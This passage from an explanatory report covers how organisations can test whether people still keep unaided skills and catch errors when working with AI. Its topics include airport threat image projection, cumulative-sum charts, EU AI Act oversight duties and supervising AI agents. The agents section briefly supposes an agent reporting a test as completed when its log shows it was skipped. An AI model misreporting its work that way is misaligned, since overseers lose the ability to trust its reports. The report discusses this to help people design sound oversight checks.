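### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Security officers look for guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images of bags, but real threats are so rare that officers get almost no feedback on whether they would spot one. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports use software that adds a pre-recorded image of a threat to the X-ray image of a real bag. The officer then learns whether she detected it, and airports also use the results to measure performance.

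Projecting a gun into the X-ray image of a bag has an advantage over planting errors in an AI's output, because an officer who searches the image without software that marks suspicious objects is using the skill the airport wants to measure. If the airport adds such software, it has to decide whether the software will mark the projected gun too. The test shows whether the officer responds to the mark if the gun is marked, and whether she still searches the rest of the bag if it isn't.

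The projected images may also make officers better at finding threats than they would be without the system. People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one, and projecting more threats counteracts this. The catch rate could also overstate officers' skill if the projected objects look artificial, because officers could learn to recognise the projection instead of the gun.

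It is less clear whether threat image projection maintains skill. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests that it could improve detection, because feedback motivates people and motivation has improved performance on other mental tasks, but this is an inference from other research. To test it, researchers would have to assign some officers to work with projected images and others without them, then test both groups on the same bags.

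### Cumulative-sum charts

An employer that plants errors every week to test its reviewers can track the results with a *cumulative-sum chart*. The chart keeps a running score that rises when a reviewer misses an error and falls when she catches one. If the score reaches a set limit, the employer investigates.

Suppose a reviewer should catch 90% of seeded errors, and the employer wants to know if she slips to 80%. A miss is twice as likely at the lower rate (20% instead of 10%), so it is fairly strong evidence of a decline. A catch is only slightly less likely (80% instead of 90%), so it is weak evidence against one. The logarithms of these ratios are about 0.69 and −0.12, or roughly 6 to −1. The employer therefore adds 6 points for a miss and subtracts 1 for a catch, but never lets the score fall below zero. In this example, the limit is 30:

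| Seeded error | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | 6 |
| 3 | Caught | 5 |
| 4 | Caught | 4 |
| 5 | Missed | 10 |
| 6 | Missed | 16 |
| 7 | Caught | 15 |
| 8 | Missed | 21 |
| 9 | Caught | 20 |
| 10 | Missed | 26 |
| 11 | Missed | 32 |

A reviewer who still catches 90% of errors loses 0.3 points per error on average, so her score keeps returning to zero. A reviewer who catches only 80% gains 0.4 points per error on average, so her score climbs. With a limit of 30, the first reviewer triggers a false alarm about once every 920 seeded errors, and the second triggers a true alarm after about 61. If each sees two seeded errors a week, that means one false alarm in nearly nine years and a true alarm after about seven months.

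The chart works only if the reviewer's starting catch rate is 90%. A reviewer who has always caught 85% of errors gains an average of 0.05 points per error and will eventually set off the alarm without having got any worse. The employer should measure the reviewer's catch rate before setting the scoring.

### Why pooling helps

An employer could instead compare the catch rate in two periods. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 196 seeded errors in each period, by the formula used earlier for colonoscopies. If each worker sees two seeded errors a week, each period would have to last 98 weeks for one worker or about five weeks for a team of 20.

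Pooling also speeds up a cumulative-sum chart, but the limit has to be raised. The team sees 40 seeded errors a week, so a limit of 30 would produce a false alarm about every 23 weeks. A limit of 50 would produce one about every four or five years and still detect a real decline after about 110 errors, or just under three weeks.

Smaller declines take much longer to detect. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the team would need about 680 seeded errors per period, or 17 weeks. Detecting a change takes even larger samples when results vary more by chance, as detection rates in colonoscopy do. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 colonoscopies per phase in each of their two experience groups to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. By the same formula, detecting a change of that size takes about 1,370 colonoscopies per phase, roughly as many as they planned for both groups together.

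If the share of planted errors that the team catches falls from 90% to 80%, that could mean that everyone lost 10 points, or that half the team lost 20 and the rest lost nothing, so the employer would still have to test people individually. The employer should also vary the planted errors, because if all 20 people see the same unusually hard one, the team's score can drop even if nobody's skill has declined.

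Professional bodies can pool results across employers. A national register such as Norway's Gastronet could reveal a small decline that no single hospital would notice, if hospitals record whether the AI was on during each procedure.

### What European rules require

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act bear directly on the competence of people who work with AI, but none requires a test with the AI switched off. In the Act, a provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses such a system.

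| Article | Who has to act | What they have to do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
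| 26, deployers' duties | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent people | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, in areas such as employment and education, and the later one applies to AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, gives medical devices as an example of such products, so a hospital's mammogram software would probably fall under the August 2028 date.

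Article 4 of the EU's AI Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this to a duty to support the development of AI literacy, and organisations need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the regulation, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the article requires no certificates or standard training, but advises organisations to keep records of what they do.

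AI literacy means knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly and recognise its risks, which is different from unaided skill. A radiologist could explain how her software works and still be unable to find a tumour without it.

Article 14 comes closer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to disregard its output and to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on it. But people can know about automation bias in general without knowing that they have lost a skill, and being able to overrule an AI doesn't help much if they can no longer tell when it is wrong.

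Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives regulators the best legal basis for testing overseers without the AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The article does not define competence, so a regulator could reasonably take it to include the ability to judge a case without the AI. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months could not use them to check whether its staff had overridden the AI more often three years earlier.

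Banks and other financial institutions can meet Article 26's duty to monitor the AI system by following the governance rules of European financial law. This provision concerns how the system operates and sets no standard for how well staff can work without it.

Regulators also lack an agreed way to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one technical standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management. The bodies writing the rest could include tests of how well people perform without AI, or whether they catch deliberately planted errors.

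### The endoscopists' curriculum

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published more specific guidance. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out six statements that the society's experts agreed on in an anonymous vote. Two of the statements are that doctors who use AI need basic competence in standard endoscopy, and that they should learn not to rely exclusively on AI for clinical decisions.

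The sixth statement recommends that hospitals track measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. Tracking these measures beforehand gives hospitals the baseline that most of the studies in earlier sections lacked. But the statement does not distinguish between procedures with and without AI, so a hospital could follow it while tracking only assisted performance after introducing AI.

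The curriculum is a professional society's position, not a law. Mori and colleagues found no prospective studies to base its statements on, so the statements rest on expert opinion.

### Costs and patient safety

Occasional unaided practice takes time, but it need not cancel out the benefit of AI. At the radiotherapy hospital, AI had made planning 15% faster. A dosimetrist there who made one plan in 20 by hand at her old speed would still save about 14% of her time on average, though less if she had become slower by hand.

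Patients may bear a cost too. The imaginary radiologist misses 17 more cancers in every hundred without the AI than with it, so switching it off for a month to test her would be hard to justify. A hospital can avoid most of the risk in two ways:

- **Old cases.** She reads archived scans for which the hospital already knows the diagnosis. No patient depends on the result, and she can find out straight away what she missed. But she knows it is a test and may try harder than usual.
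- **Unaided reading first.** She records her own reading of a new scan before the AI's marks appear, and can then change her mind. The patient still benefits from the AI, and she gets regular practice. But she may take less care because she knows the AI will follow.

Skill at colonoscopy is harder to test because patients don't want to repeat the examination. Recorded videos can test whether a doctor notices polyps, but not whether she steers the camera to where they are visible. In Pedersen and colleagues' trial, the less experienced doctors' detection rate was about 3 percentage points lower after the AI was removed than when they had it. If the AI caused that difference, a doctor who did 20 AI-free colonoscopies a quarter would miss polyps of 5 millimetres or more in about one extra patient every five months. The experienced doctors found no fewer polyps without AI, so the risk may be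 smaller for them.

A seeded error in a live patient record, such as an overdose, could reach the patient if the software failed to remove it, so hospitals should plant these errors in copies of records. Frequent seeded errors could also teach staff to distrust the AI. Mori and colleagues describe *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes disregard its later advice even when it is right. Telling staff that an error was planted as soon as they have responded should reduce this.

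### Staff surveillance

Recording every override and timing every review means monitoring staff closely, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that employers could later use the data to judge performance. The paper also invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If short reviews lead to a reprimand, staff will keep files open longer without reading more of them.

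The consequences of a poor score matter as much as privacy. A radiologist who could lose her job for scoring poorly on a test without AI has reason to avoid the test or prepare specially for it. Similarly, airlines' monitoring software discourages some pilots from practising flying by hand. If a poor score leads to protected practice time, the radiologist has less to fear from an honest result.

One compromise is to give individual results to the worker and a trainer, and pooled results to managers and regulators. But a hospital cannot keep a result private if it shows that someone is unsafe to work. Pilots accept that a failed proficiency check has consequences, but they know the standard in advance and can train to meet it. Employers could likewise publish the minimum score and keep results above it out of performance reviews.

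*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also mentions "guardian agents", AI systems that would watch for signs that a person's oversight was getting worse. Since the AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers employment, a system that scored reviewers might count as high-risk. If so, from December 2027 an employer would have to tell workers and their representatives before using it.

### Which skills are worth keeping

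Monitoring every skill that AI takes over would be wasteful, because people can safely lose some of them. Pocket calculators are the usual example. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. They also suggest that generative AI might be different because it can take over composing ideas, as well as the storage and calculation that earlier tools took over. They present this as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

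Which skills a hospital can give up depends on what happens when the AI is unavailable or wrong, so a hospital cannot work this out from the calculator studies. If the radiotherapy hospital's planning software fails for a day and patients can safely wait, most dosimetrists may not need to draw up a plan quickly by hand. They still need to recognise a dangerous plan, because one could appear on any working day. If they can do this only after making many plans themselves, the hospital also has to keep some planning by hand.

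A skill also matters if people need it to learn something else. A trainee who never searches for polyps without AI may not learn what normal tissue looks like. Mori and colleagues make no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, because the evidence is too limited.

Not everyone has to keep every skill. A hospital could have four of its 20 dosimetrists regularly plan treatments by hand, as long as one of them is always on duty. It should make that choice deliberately and write down who would do the work if the AI failed. Otherwise, each person may assume that someone else can still do it.

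### People who supervise AI agents

AI agents carry out many steps of a task on their own, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. A programmer who supervises one may rarely need to write code by hand, but she still needs to tell whether the agent has done what she wanted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how this checking can become superficial. People who receive many requests for approval may stop reading them closely. Experienced developers have also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

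Tests for a programmer who now supervises an AI agent should match her new job. To see whether she checks the agent's work, her employer could plant a report that lists a test as completed when the log shows the agent skipped it. The employer could also give her the raw logs from an old failure and ask her to find the cause without AI. Timing her as she writes a routine program from memory would reveal the loss of a skill she may no longer need.

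A harder objection is that AI may become so good that human checks add nothing. Margondai and colleagues note that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. If the AI is usually right and the supervisor is not, her corrections may make the work worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* replies that current rules still require oversight and that no agent will be perfect. Neither point shows that a particular supervisor catches enough mistakes to justify her interventions.

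An employer can plant errors in the work a reviewer checks to help judge whether her skill is worth maintaining in that job, as long as it also counts how often she rejects correct work. The skill is worth maintaining if she catches serious mistakes that automatic checks miss and rarely rejects correct work. If she does not, and training does not help, the employer should stop treating her approval as a safeguard and find another one.
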